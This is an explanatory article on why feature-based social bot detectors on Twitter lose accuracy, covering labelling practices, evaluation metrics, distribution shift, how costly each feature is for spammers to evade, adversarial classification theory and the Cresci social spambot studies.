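# Why feature-based social bot detectors lose accuracy, and what that shows about supervised detection

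## What is a feature-based bot detector, and how is its accuracy measured?

A social bot is a social media account that software runs at least partly and that its operator has made to look like a person's. Some social bots are useful, or at least harmless. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2015) mentions bots that pass on news and bots that answer customers' questions for a company. Others spread spam or malware, or make politicians look more popular than they are. During the 2010 US midterm elections, bots supported some candidates and smeared their opponents with thousands of tweets that linked to fake news sites.

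Platforms delete large numbers of bot accounts but keep their methods secret, so researchers and journalists depend on detectors that outsiders build. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) dates the first paper on detecting automated accounts to January 2010 and classifies more than 230 detectors proposed since. The great majority of the early ones work the same way. Researchers collect accounts, label each one as bot or human, and describe each by a list of measurable traits, called features, such as its number of followers or the share of its posts that contain links. A standard learning algorithm then finds the combinations of features that separate the two groups. A program that learns from labelled accounts in this way is a supervised detector. Many supervised detectors scored above 90% when they were published and then did badly on later or different bots. Explaining this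 drop requires knowing what the published scores measured.

### Who counts as a bot

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of a social bot. Ferrara and colleagues define it as an algorithm that automatically produces content and interacts with people, imitating them and possibly trying to change how they behave. Grimme and colleagues (2017), in *Social Bots*, found this slightly too narrow and extended the term to semi-automatic agents. Stieglitz and colleagues (2017), in *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?*, define social bots by how closely they imitate people, whether their purpose is malicious, neutral or benign, and classify accounts that only send out messages without imitating anyone as spam bots.

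Researchers disagree about what "bot" means partly because different fields adopted the word separately. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, note that security researchers already used "bot" for a computer taken over by malware. When automated accounts appeared on social networks, the same community wrote of "socialbots", in one word, meaning adversaries who infiltrate a network under a false identity. Social scientists write "social bot" in two words and mean something broader. Cresci finds a similar split, with computer scientists defining bots by activity level and degree of automation, and social scientists by their political or social effects. A 2025 literature review, *Social Media Bot Detection Research*, reported that "bot" still has no clear definition.

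Accounts that a person and a program share, which researchers call cyborgs, are hard to label for anyone building a detector. A person might let software post for part of the day, or a program's owner might step in to answer replies. Gorwa and Guilbeault point out that nobody has settled how much automation it takes for a person's account to count as something else. But every account used to train a supervised detector must be labeled as a bot or not, so two teams that draw the line in different places will produce different detectors, even from the same accounts.

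### Building a detector

In *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) describe how they built a detector from start to finish. It became Botometer, the best-known general-purpose detector, meaning one intended to catch every kind of bot. They started with a public dataset of about 15,000 bots and 16,000 human accounts on Twitter. For each account, they downloaded up to 200 of its recent tweets and up to 100 recent tweets that mentioned it, then computed 1,150 features from this data.

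Profile features include the age of the account, its numbers of friends and followers, the number of digits in its screen name, and whether it still has the default picture. Content features record the length of tweets, the frequency of nouns and verbs, and the emotional tone of the words. Timing features record the gaps between posts. Network features describe who retweets and mentions whom, and a related group describes the other accounts involved. There are so many features because Varol and colleagues usually stored several statistics for each quantity. For many quantities, including the gaps between tweets, they stored eight, among them the minimum, median, standard deviation and entropy.

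They then tried four off-the-shelf algorithms, and the random forest did best. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, in their case 100. Each tree sorts accounts through a series of questions about single features, such as whether an account posts more than a certain number of tweets an hour or has a default profile. At each step, the training algorithm picks the question that best separates the labelled bots from the labelled people. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the accounts, and each question is picked from a random subset of the features, so the trees make different mistakes. Averaging the trees' outputs gives a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more bot-like accounts.

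The method has changed little. In *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection*, Katyal (2026) trained a random forest of 300 trees on 24 features, all from the account's profile and history.

Features come from the platform's public data, but the labels have to come from somewhere else, because outsiders cannot look up who runs an account. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) examined 28 datasets, and in most of them people had labelled the accounts by inspecting them. When Varol and colleagues labelled 3,000 accounts this way, they gave four volunteers examples of bots and of people but no precise rules. The volunteers spent about 35 seconds on each account. When two of them judged the same account, they agreed 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.41, where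 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

Other teams use honeypots to find bots. In *Seven Months with the Devils*, Lee, Eoff and Caverlee (2011) ran 60 Twitter accounts that posted random messages, which gave real people no reason to follow them. These accounts attracted 36,000 candidate "content polluters", and Varol and colleagues took their initial 15,000 bots from this study. For examples of human accounts, Lee and colleagues sampled Twitter accounts at random and kept those that were still active and not suspended three months later.

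Yang, Harkreader and Gu (2013), in *Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers*, identified spammers by the malicious links they posted. They crawled nearly 500,000 accounts, checked the links in the accounts' tweets against Google's blacklist, and opened the links in a virtual machine to see whether a site tampered with the machine's files or processes. They then manually checked the accounts with malicious links in more than 10% of their tweets, which left 2,060 spammers. This definition excluded ordinary advertisers and did not depend on automation, so a person who posted such links by hand would have been put in the same class as a program.

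Researchers can also buy bots. For *Fame for sale* (2015), Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues ordered 3,000 fake followers from three websites in April 2013, at 13 to 19 dollars per thousand. Two of the websites delivered more than ordered, and Twitter suspended 155 accounts almost at once, which left 3,351. The human accounts belonged to 469 volunteers who had solved a CAPTCHA and 1,481 Italians who had tweeted about the 2013 election and whom two sociologists had both judged genuine.

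The largest benchmark, TwiBot-22, contains a million users. According to *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025), a program called Snorkel combines the outputs of eight hand-written rules and seven earlier feature-based classifiers into one label per user. The labels therefore depend partly on older detectors.

Each of these methods collects only certain kinds of accounts. Honeypots collect accounts that follow strangers, blacklists collect accounts that post dangerous links, and buying accounts yields those that the top shops in a web search had in stock that month.

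### Scoring it

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 accounts, of which 100 are bots.

| | Flagged as bot | Left alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| People | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All accounts | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Five measures follow from these counts.

- Recall is the share of bots that the detector flags: 80 / 100 = 0.80.
- Specificity is the share of genuine accounts that it leaves alone: 855 / 900 = 0.95. One minus specificity is the false positive rate, here 0.05.
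- Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really are bots: 80 / 125 = 0.64.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity: (0.80 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.875.

The detector's plain accuracy, the share of all accounts it classifies correctly, is 93.5%. This makes the detector look better than it is, because a program that never flagged any account would be right 90% of the time. That program's balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as for guessing.

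Precision and F1 also depend on the proportion of bots among the accounts tested. On a set of 500 bots and 500 people, the same detector, with the same recall and specificity, flags 400 bots and 25 people. Precision rises to 0.94 and F1 to 0.86, although the detector is no better. With 50 bots among the 1,000 accounts, precision drops to 0.46 and F1 to 0.58.

Many published test sets are half bots. Cresci and colleagues discarded fake followers at random until they had 1,950, to match their 1,950 human accounts. They chose an even split because nobody knew the true proportion and their classifiers did best with it. But Twitter estimated in 2013 that false or spam accounts made up less than 5% of its monthly active users. A classifier's precision would be lower in a population like that than on an evenly split test set.

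Many papers report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen person. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. The AUC does not depend on a cut-off score or on the proportion of accounts that are bots, so users cannot tell from it how many flagged accounts belong to people.

### The held-out test

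A detector that memorised its training accounts would classify them perfectly, so researchers test it on accounts held out of training. Varol and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the accounts into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, repeated this until each part had served as the test set, and averaged the results, which gave an AUC of 0.95.

The held-back accounts are new to the classifier, but they come from the same honeypots and the same months, with labels from the same procedure. Any quirk of the collection therefore appears in both the training and test data, and the classifier can raise its measured accuracy by using it. The result is a fair estimate of the detector's accuracy only on accounts collected in exactly this way.

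Starting in October 2015, Varol and colleagues monitored about a tenth of public tweets for three months and kept some 14 million active English-language accounts. They scored these with the honeypot-trained classifier, divided them into ten bands by score, and drew 300 from each band. The volunteers labelled these 3,000 accounts by hand, and the classifier's AUC on them was 0.85.

Varol and colleagues attribute the drop to newer bots that were missing from the training data. They may well be right, but the two collections differ in more than age. One set of bots was selected with bait, the other by an activity threshold and human judgment. Sampling evenly from every score band also brought in far more borderline accounts than a random sample would have. The experiment therefore shows that accuracy fell but doesn't establish why. Hays and colleagues found that classifiers trained on one benchmark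 generally do poorly on others, so the loss is not limited to this pair of datasets.

Katyal's recent detector has an AUC of 0.977 in five-fold cross-validation on 2,432 accounts. In that corpus, 46% of the human accounts have Twitter's verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots. Learning this difference improves the classifier's score on held-out accounts from the same corpus, and would do so even if most people it later had to classify had no badge. The only outside accounts Katyal tried were a sample of 100 without labels, so the detector's accuracy on them could not be measured.

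### Shift and decay

Distribution shift is any difference between the accounts used to train a detector and the accounts it is used on. Cresci attributes the harm to the fact that most learning algorithms are designed for a stationary environment, where new cases resemble old ones, and a neutral one, where nobody is trying to fool the algorithm. Bot operators violate both conditions. Shift also arises without an adversary, when ordinary people change their habits, when the platform changes, or when the training accounts were a poor sample.

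A shift can damage a detector in two ways that call for different remedies. The first is model decay, in which the trained classifier gets worse but retraining it on the same features would restore its accuracy. Suppose a detector uses only one feature, the share of posts that contain links. In the training data, people put links in about 20% of their posts and bots in about 60%, so the classifier sets its threshold at 40%. If operators later cut their bots' share to 35%, the classifier misses nearly all of them. A retrained classifier would set the threshold somewhere below 30% and catch most of them again.

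If the operators go all the way down to 20%, bots and people look the same on this feature, so no dividing line can separate them. Feature decay is this loss of a feature's ability to separate bots from people, which retraining the classifier can't restore. With hundreds of features the problem is less severe, because some may decay while others still work, and a retrained classifier can rely on those.

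To tell the two apart, researchers train a new classifier on the new accounts, using the same features, and compare it with the old classifier on those accounts. Varol and colleagues' random forest reached an AUC of 0.89 when trained and tested on the hand-labelled accounts alone, compared with 0.85 for the honeypot-trained version. Retraining recovered four of the ten lost points. The other six could be due to feature decay, but they could equally reflect a training set about a tenth the size of the old one, inconsistent labels, or the surplus of borderline accounts.

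Varol and colleagues also report 0.94 after merging old and new data, but this doesn't show a nearly full recovery, because the merged test set includes the old honeypot bots, which were always easy to detect. The scores from a classifier trained on 10,000 honeypot accounts and 2,000 hand-labelled ones are more informative. People clustered around 0.1, honeypot bots around 0.9 and newer bots around 0.6. Even with newer bots in its training data, the classifier scored them much closer to people than it did the honeypot bots.

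According to Cresci's review, early detectors were based on the assumption that bots and people are clearly separable, and that each malicious account has features of its own that distinguish it from a legitimate one. This assumption made it reasonable to examine accounts one at a time. If it holds, an ageing detector needs only newly labelled accounts and perhaps a few better features. Cresci judged in 2020 that it no longer held, because the newest bots resembled genuine accounts more than they resembled older bots.

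## Why can bot operators defeat some features cheaply and others not?

If newer bots resemble genuine accounts, one likely reason is that their operators changed the traits that gave older bots away. Some traits are much cheaper to change than others. In *Die Free or Live Hard?* (2011) and a longer version published in 2013, Yang and colleagues identified spammers by their malicious links and tried to work out how hard each feature was to fake.

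### What the earlier detectors missed

Yang and colleagues rebuilt four detectors that other teams had published in 2010. They tested each one by ten-fold cross-validation on the 2,060 spammers from their crawl of 485,721 accounts and on 20,000 other accounts that had posted no malicious links. The best used 62 features and caught 78% of the spammers, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. The worst used seven features and, with one of the learning algorithms, caught only 61%. In the 2011 version of the study, which covered three rebuilt detectors and a smaller sample, the best caught 73% and the worst 51%.

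They then looked at the spammers that each detector had missed. In number of followers and in follow ratio (accounts followed divided by followers), the missed spammers looked more like the crawl as a whole than like other spammers. Spammers in general tweeted much less than ordinary accounts, but the missed ones had tweeted much more than other spammers.

Yang and colleagues conclude that spammers were evolving to escape detection, but this comparison is weaker evidence for that than it seems. A detector that relies on follower counts will miss spammers with ordinary follower counts, whether they bought followers recently or had them all along. The crawl was also a single snapshot, so it doesn't show whether any account changed.

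Individual cases are more direct evidence. One spammer posted quotations from the football coach Vince Lombardi between links to phishing and scam sites, which lowers the share of tweets that contain a link. Another worded the same bait in three ways, which defeats a count of duplicate tweets. Eight websites openly sold followers.

### Comparing cost with profit

Yang and colleagues define the robustness of a feature F as

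R(F) = C(F) − P(F)

C(F) is the money, time and effort a spammer must spend to get past the detector's threshold for feature F. P(F) is the spammer's profit from the behaviour in question. If C(F) is much higher than P(F), evasion is unprofitable and the feature is robust.

They work through the follow ratio first. Spammers follow large numbers of strangers to get their attention, and few of the strangers follow back, so the ratio is high. Suppose a detector flags every account with a ratio above T. A spammer who wants to follow N accounts then needs N / T followers. If each follower costs c, and each followed account brings in a profit of p, then

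R = (N / T) × c − N × p

At the time, Twitter limited accounts that followed more than 2,000 others according to how many followers they had, so 2,000 is a natural value for N. The eight websites charged between $0.0049 and $0.049 per follower. With T at 1, the strictest value Yang and colleagues consider, the spammer needs 2,000 followers, which cost between about $10 and $98. Yang and colleagues give a figure of $50, which is close to the cost at the average of the eight prices.

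Other prices from the period fall in the same range. SecurityWeek's *Fake Twitter Followers Selling by the Thousands* cites research by the security firm Barracuda Networks that found an average price of $11 per thousand, or $22 for 2,000. At the prices Cresci and colleagues paid for fake followers in 2013, 2,000 would have cost $26 to $38.

The formula factors to R = N × (c / T − p), so whether evasion pays doesn't depend on N, the number of accounts the spammer follows. Evasion pays whenever one followed account earns more than c / T, which is between half a cent and five cents at T = 1. Yang and colleagues assume that it earns much more than that, but they give no figure for p.

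The detector's designer can raise the spammer's costs only a little by lowering T, because at T = 1 the rule already flags everyone who follows more accounts than they have followers, including many ordinary people.

The share of tweets with malicious links works the same way. If the detector flags only accounts above 10%, a spammer who wants to post 20 malicious links needs 200 tweets. Software can easily post the other 180. Yang and colleagues therefore rate this feature's robustness as low too, along with that of most other features that depend only on what an account posts.

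### Features that cost the spammer victims

Some features are hard to change because changing them interferes with the spammer's business. Yang and colleagues designed several with this in mind, observing that spammers control their own behaviour but not that of the accounts they follow.

One of these features is based on the popularity of the accounts that an account follows. A first version takes the average number of followers those accounts have. Spammers follow strangers more or less at random, so their average is low, but they can easily raise it. If a spammer follows 100 accounts with 100 followers each, following one celebrity with a million followers raises the average from 100 to about 10,000.

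The better version uses the median, which following one celebrity hardly changes. It divides the number of accounts followed by the median number of followers that those accounts have. A person who follows 100 friends with 100 followers each gets a value of 1, and a spammer who follows 2,000 such accounts gets 20. To lower this to an ordinary value by raising the median, the spammer would have to replace about 1,000 of those accounts with popular ones, such as celebrities and institutions, which are unlikely to fall for a scam.

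The clustering coefficient measures how many of an account's neighbours in the network are linked to each other. It is

2e / (K × (K − 1))

where K is the number of neighbours and e the number of links among them. With 10 neighbours, 45 links are possible, and if nine of them exist the coefficient is 0.2. People mostly follow friends, relatives and colleagues, who tend to know each other. A spammer's targets are strangers to one another, so the coefficient is low. To raise it, a spammer would have to pick victims who are already connected, which takes more work and leaves fewer people to choose from.

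This argument is incomplete because Yang and colleagues treated an account's followers as its neighbours when they computed the coefficient, and followers can be bought. A merchant whose fake accounts all follow one another could raise the coefficient of every customer. Yang and colleagues accept that spammers could build fake links among themselves, but argue that this would make the spammers less efficient at reaching victims and that methods for finding clusters of fake accounts might catch them.

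The costs are also specific to spammers who make money when strangers click on their links. An operator who wants to make a politician look popular doesn't need to follow thousands of strangers, so evading the clustering coefficient and the median feature costs that operator little or nothing.

### Account age and the price of an old account

Yang and colleagues also rate account age as highly robust, because nobody can change the date on which an account was opened. A spammer could buy an old account, but Yang and colleagues judge this to be very expensive. Their evidence is a single bid of $1,550, reported on a 2008 web page. The account had more than 1,390 followers, so the bidder was paying for more than its age.

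For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought about 121,000 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, with Twitter's permission. Prices ran from $0.01 to $0.20 per account, with a median of $0.04. Merchants registered accounts months before selling them and advertised some as "pre-aged". Buyers wanted these because Twitter disabled new accounts on weak signs of abuse but older ones only on much stronger signs.

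Merchants could therefore produce months-old accounts in bulk just by waiting. Accounts several years old would be harder to produce, because a merchant would have had to create them years earlier.

More recent prices suggest a similar distinction. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports that the text-message check needed to open a fake account on X, formerly Twitter, cost $0.10 on average in the year to July 2025. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 marketplaces, covering X and four other platforms, at a median price of $157. Buyers were presumably paying for an audience and a posting history as well as age. An established identity is still expensive, but an operator doesn't have to buy one to get past a detector that measures only the account's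 opening date.

Cheap accounts also weaken the case for the median feature. A spammer who uses half of an account's follows on celebrities can recover the lost reach by running a second account, which costs four cents at the median price Thomas and colleagues paid. Yang and colleagues calculate the cost of evasion per account and leave this option out.

Prices also depend on rules unrelated to the detector. Thomas and colleagues found Facebook accounts offered for about $0.10 without phone verification and for $0.45 to $1.50 with it. According to the University of Cambridge, text-message verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $0.08 in Russia, and the researchers attribute Japan's high price to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. A feature can therefore become more or less robust even if neither the feature nor the detector changes.

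### Robust features and useful features

Yang and colleagues rate 16 features as low in robustness, 4 as medium and 4 as high. The four high ones are account age, the clustering coefficient, the median feature and betweenness centrality, which measures how many of the shortest paths between other accounts run through a given account. The paper's table differs slightly, listing 25 features with 15 low, 6 medium and 4 high. It rates the follow ratio as medium, although they argue in the text that $50 is enough to defeat it.

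Their own detector used eight features from earlier work and ten new ones. As a random forest, it caught 84.8% of the spammers with a false positive rate of 0.4%. The best rival, also a random forest, caught 78% with a false positive rate of 0.6%. With only the eight older features, their detector caught 73.7% and its false positive rate rose to 1.3%, so most of its advantage came from the new ones.

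This gain shows that the new features added information about spammers as they were at the time of the crawl, but it doesn't show that the features are robust. The spammers in the test set had never faced a detector that used these features, so they had no reason to disguise them. Only three of the ten new features have a high rating, and three have a low one. The detector did badly when other researchers later tried it on newer bots.

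Yang and colleagues also ran a version of the detector on 3,500 randomly chosen, unlabelled accounts, and it flagged 70. When they checked these by hand, they found 37 spammers, 25 accounts that advertised products and 8 that were neither. They count the advertisers as successes and report that 88.6% of the flags were right. But they had excluded advertisers from their definition of a spammer when they labelled the training data, and by that definition 53% of the flags were right.

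They also ranked the 18 features by how well each separated spammers from other accounts. They used three measures, two of which appear below. Information gain is how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the label, and several features tie for first on it. The robustness ratings come from their table.

| Feature | How to evade it | Robustness | Rank by information gain | Rank by AUC |
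|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tweets with links | Add harmless tweets | Low | 4 | 2 |
| Follow ratio | Buy followers | Medium | 1 | 15 |
| Share of tweets sent by unregistered software | Post through the website | Medium | 1 | 3 |
| Account age | Obtain an old account | High | 1 | 7 |
| Clustering coefficient | Choose victims who know each other | High | 7 | 6 |
| Median feature | Follow many popular accounts | High | 17 | 16 |

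Yang and colleagues say the ranks are unrelated to robustness. The share of tweets with links ranks second by AUC, but a spammer can change it at almost no cost. The median feature, which they consider hard to evade, ranks near the bottom on both measures.

The training data doesn't record how hard each feature is for a bot operator to change, so a learning algorithm can't take this into account. A random forest chooses its splits by how well they separate the labelled accounts. It will therefore rely on an easily changed feature as readily as on one that is hard to change, and its cross-validated accuracy will be high either way.

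The third feature in the table shows that an estimate of how hard a feature is to evade can quickly go wrong. Twitter labelled tweets from unregistered programs as coming from its "API", the interface through which software posts. Yang and colleagues argue that avoiding this label would be expensive for spammers, because posting through the website takes much more work. But SecurityWeek reports that most fake accounts tweeted automatically through Twitter.com. Once a program can operate the website, the extra work largely disappears.

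Yang and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call their model a first attempt. They write that a proper estimate would need to measure spammers' profits, the cost of losing a good account and the behaviours that lead Twitter to suspend an account, none of which they had measured. They described the analysis as quantitative in the 2011 version and as qualitative in the 2013 paper.

The model also treats each feature separately, although one purchase can change several, as when bought followers improve both the follower count and the follow ratio. For some features, including those that count mutual follows, the calculation leaves out profit, so the values of R are not on a common scale. The ratings are best read as informed judgments about which ways of evading detection would hurt a spammer's business.

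### What theory proves about publishing a rule

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi et al., 2004) formalizes this comparison of cost and profit as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Each change to a feature has a cost, and the adversary disguises an item only if the total cost is less than the gain from fooling the classifier.

One experiment used 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails from a linguistics mailing list. A naive Bayes filter, which adds up the evidence from each word separately, missed 94 of the spam emails. When a simulated spammer who knew the filter could add up to 20 harmless words to each email, the filter missed all 481. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408 rather than all 481, because few words have many synonyms.

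Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that anticipated the disguise. It missed 93 emails when the spammer added words and 164 when the spammer used synonyms. This recovery depends on the strong assumption that each side knows the other's costs and gains.

When Dalvi and colleagues let the word-adding game run for many rounds, it never settled. The words that the spammer added became common in spam, so the filter began to count them as signs of spam and the spammer switched to others. Once the old words no longer counted as signs of spam, the spammer returned to them. Dalvi and colleagues proved that a stable outcome always exists in one simple case, where turning one item into another either costs one unit or is impossible, but they left the general case open.

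In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) call it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly. But they also give efficient methods for learning enough about a linear classifier, one that adds up weighted features, to evade it. Keeping the rule secret therefore gives limited protection. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) make this point more generally, noting that details leak and that outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions.

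A game between two players can model how well a classification rule works when everyone knows it. The first player publishes a classifier, aiming to classify people correctly by their original features. The second player then changes his features to be accepted whenever the cost of doing so is less than the gain.

Whether operators can defeat a feature depends on how much it costs to change. Hardt and colleagues call a cost separable if it depends only on the difference between a value assigned to a person's final features and a value assigned to the original ones, as when someone has to buy more followers. For separable costs, they give an efficient algorithm whose accuracy comes as close as desired to the best that any published rule could achieve. The resulting rule accepts anyone whose features would have cost at least a threshold amount to acquire. It gives no weight to a feature that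 anyone can change for free, however well that feature separated the groups before the rule was published.

If bot operators can buy followers, a detector's follower threshold has to rise by the number they are willing to buy. Suppose a bot that escapes detection earns its operator $50 and followers cost 2.5 cents each. The operator will then buy up to 2,000 of them. A published rule based on follower count alone would have to require more than 2,000 to keep out a new bot, and most people don't have that many.

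In the model of Hardt and colleagues, honest people near the threshold also change their features to get over it, which keeps the rule accurate. Few Twitter users would buy followers to satisfy a bot detector. If only bot operators responded, the higher threshold would flag many genuine accounts. The theorem therefore shows that publishing a rule need not make it useless, but not that the best published rule will be good. If all the features that separate bots from people are easy to change, the best rule may be little better than guessing.

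For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues prove that finding a near-optimal rule is NP-hard, even if the designer knows the correct label of every account. No algorithm can therefore do it in a reasonable time for large populations unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that local optima, rules that no small change would improve, are also hard to find.

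Hardt and colleagues also tested their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Half the reviews were spam, and the researchers simulated spammers who adapted to the classification rule. The algorithm beat a standard classifier even when the spammers adapted only a little and its estimates of how hard each feature was to change were partly wrong. A mixture of the two did better than either in many conditions, because it gave weight both to how well a feature separated spam from legitimate reviews and to how hard the feature was to change.

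The costs in this experiment were assumptions, as they were for Yang and colleagues, and the two teams sometimes made opposite assumptions. Hardt and colleagues treat links as hard to remove, since a spam message is worthless without its link. Yang and colleagues rate the share of tweets with links as easy to change, since a spammer can keep every link and add harmless tweets. Both can be right, because one feature is a count and the other a proportion. The teams also disagree about followers, which Hardt and colleagues treat as one of the harder features to increase, although on a different platform. On Twitter, eight websites were selling followers for less than five cents each.

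## What happened when the detector built for evolving spammers met newer bots?

Yang and colleagues designed their features to catch spammers who were already evading older detectors. Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017), in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, tried the resulting detector on bots with other purposes. They call crude accounts that repeat the same kind of spam "traditional spambots", and accounts with convincing profiles and mostly harmless posts "social spambots". They tested Twitter, human judges and published detectors, and argue that social spambots are a new wave, so similar to people when examined one at a time that Twitter, the judges and most of the detectors miss them.

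### Three groups of social spambots

In the 2014 mayoral election in Rome, one of the runners-up hired a marketing firm that promoted him with almost 1,000 automated accounts. Each had a stolen photo, an invented biography and a false location. The accounts posted a few tweets a day, mostly quotations from famous people, songs and YouTube videos. Whenever the candidate tweeted, all of them retweeted him within minutes. Dozens of real people replied to the quotations but got no answer.

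Another 3,457 bots spent months promoting Talnts, a phone app for hiring artists. Most of their tweets were harmless, but now and then a bot would address a real user and recommend the paid version. The smallest group, 464 bots, advertised products on Amazon and mixed the links with ordinary tweets.

Based on the totals in *Social Fingerprinting* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017), the politician's bots each followed about 4,060 accounts on average and had about 4,070 followers, a follow ratio (accounts followed divided by followers) of 1.0. The Amazon bots each followed about 1,770 accounts on average and had 2,910 followers, a ratio of 0.6. Many real people followed these bots, drawn in part by profile pictures of attractive young women, so a rule that flagged ratios above 1 would have missed the average bot in both groups.

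Cresci and colleagues looked for bots among accounts that shared an activity, such as retweeting the candidate, by comparing each account with all the others. They judged half of the candidate's retweeters to be bots, 94.5% of the accounts that used the Talnts hashtag, and 89% of those that tweeted suspicious Amazon links. Their two annotators, both postgraduate students, agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.824 on the candidate's retweeters but only 0.351 on the Amazon accounts. The Amazon labels are therefore less certain, but the low kappa needn't mean that many of them are wrong, because kappa tends to be low when nearly every account in a set belongs to one class, as in the Amazon set.

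The genuine accounts came from 3,474 random Twitter users who answered simple questions sent to them. An answer is good evidence that a person runs the account, but the sample leaves out everyone who ignores questions from strangers.

### What Twitter removed

Cresci and colleagues waited years, then checked each account through Twitter's programming interface, which returns different error codes for accounts Twitter has suspended and accounts their owners have deleted. For comparison, they also checked 1,000 of the spammers from Yang and colleagues' training data, 100 bots that sent scam links promising prize money, and the 3,351 fake followers they had bought in 2013.

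| Group | Average year of creation | Still on Twitter | Suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine accounts | 2011 | 96.5% | 0.2% |
| Politician's bots | 2012 | 95.2% | 4.6% |
| Talnts bots | 2014 | 96.1% | 3.9% |
| Amazon bots | 2011 | 99.6% | 0% |
| Yang and colleagues' spammers | 2009 | 88.9% | 8.6% |
| Scam-link bots | 2014 | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| Bought fake followers | 2012 | 25.4% | 73.5% |

The social spambots' accounts stayed on Twitter at about the same rate as people's accounts, and the Amazon bots' accounts stayed at a higher rate. Cresci and colleagues interpret this as a failure of detection, but outsiders can't tell whether Twitter failed to notice these accounts or noticed them and left them up. Advertising Amazon products between quotations is a much weaker reason to suspend an account than sending scam links.

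Suspension rates also don't divide neatly between social and traditional spambots. Yang and colleagues' spammers had posted links to malicious sites, yet 89% of them were still on Twitter, a rate far closer to that of the social spambots than to that of the scam-link bots. Cresci and colleagues conclude that suspension depended on an account's type and behavior, not its age. They point out that Twitter had suspended 99% of the scam-link bots, although these were younger than most of the social spambots.

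### What people recognised

To test human judgement, Cresci and colleagues used CrowdFlower, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers had to be Twitter users who were comfortable with technology. They labelled 4,428 accounts as spambot or genuine, or said they couldn't tell, and earned ten cents for every five accounts. Three workers judged each account, and the majority decided its label. The 247 workers, from 42 countries, gave 13,284 answers. During the task, 142 accounts disappeared or became private, which left 4,286.

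The workers recognised 1,267 of 1,377 genuine accounts (92%) and 1,385 of 1,516 traditional spambots (91%), but only 328 of 1,393 social spambots (24%).

The 24% is an average of three very different results. In the same paper's benchmark, the workers caught 8% of the politician's bots and 51% of the Amazon bots, and the totals imply that they caught about 17% of the Talnts bots. They also mistook 8% of genuine accounts for bots, so they were no more likely to suspect one of the politician's bots than a real person. They did much better than chance on the Amazon bots.

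The 91% for traditional spambots comes from an easier test than the name suggests, because all of these accounts repeatedly tweeted job offers. To check that the workers were reliable, Cresci and colleagues also mixed in 25 accounts they already knew to be bots or genuine, and dropped anyone who misjudged 30% or more of them. The bots among these 25 were traditional spambots from Yang and colleagues' data. Cresci and colleagues see this as a strength, since it guarantees that every worker could recognise a traditional spambot. But it also selects workers for the skill that the 91% measures, without checking whether they could recognise social spambots. The gap between 91% and 24% is surely real, but the selection probably widened it.

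Cresci and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two judges. Kappa was 0.007 for traditional spambots, which they misread as showing that the workers rarely agreed on these accounts, even though the majority was usually right. Suppose each worker independently recognises a traditional spambot 82% of the time. The majority of three is then right 91% of the time, and any two workers agree on about 70% of the accounts. Kappa is still zero, because people who answer "spambot" that often would agree on 70% of the accounts by chance. The workers agreed often, and their mistakes were scattered more or less at random across the accounts. For social spambots kappa was 0.186, which means that some of these accounts were consistently easier to recognise than others. This fits the large differences between the three groups.

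Practice may matter as well. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) analysed an experiment in which people shared a platform with bots that adapt by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. Participants who liked and followed bots more often were better at recognising them, and so were those whom bots contacted more often. This is a correlation, but it suggests that workers who had never knowingly met a social spambot were at a disadvantage. Knowing that bots are present doesn't seem to be enough. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024), participants read short sets of posts, knowing that some might come from bots, and tried to identify which ones did. They were right 42% of the time. But they judged single posts written by language models, while the CrowdFlower workers could look at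 whole accounts.

### What the detectors caught

Cresci and colleagues built two test sets for the detectors, one with the politician's bots and one with the Amazon bots, each combined with an equal number of genuine accounts. They left out the Talnts bots, by far the largest group, so their results don't show how well the detectors would have done on those bots.

They rebuilt Yang and colleagues' detector by computing all of its features and training it on the original data, which Yang and colleagues had provided. It caught 169 of the politician's 991 bots (a recall of 0.170) and 190 of the 464 Amazon bots (0.409). In Yang and colleagues' own tests, it had caught about 85% of spammers.

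They also sent the accounts to BotOrNot?, as Botometer was then called, and it detected 21% of the politician's bots. Ferrara and colleagues, some of whom had helped build BotOrNot?, had already warned that bots newer than its 2011 training data might well lower its accuracy. Varol and colleagues later found that profile data and tweet content were its two best sources of information for detecting simple bots. The politician's bots had detailed profiles and tweeted quotations that any person might tweet, so it is not surprising that it missed most of them.

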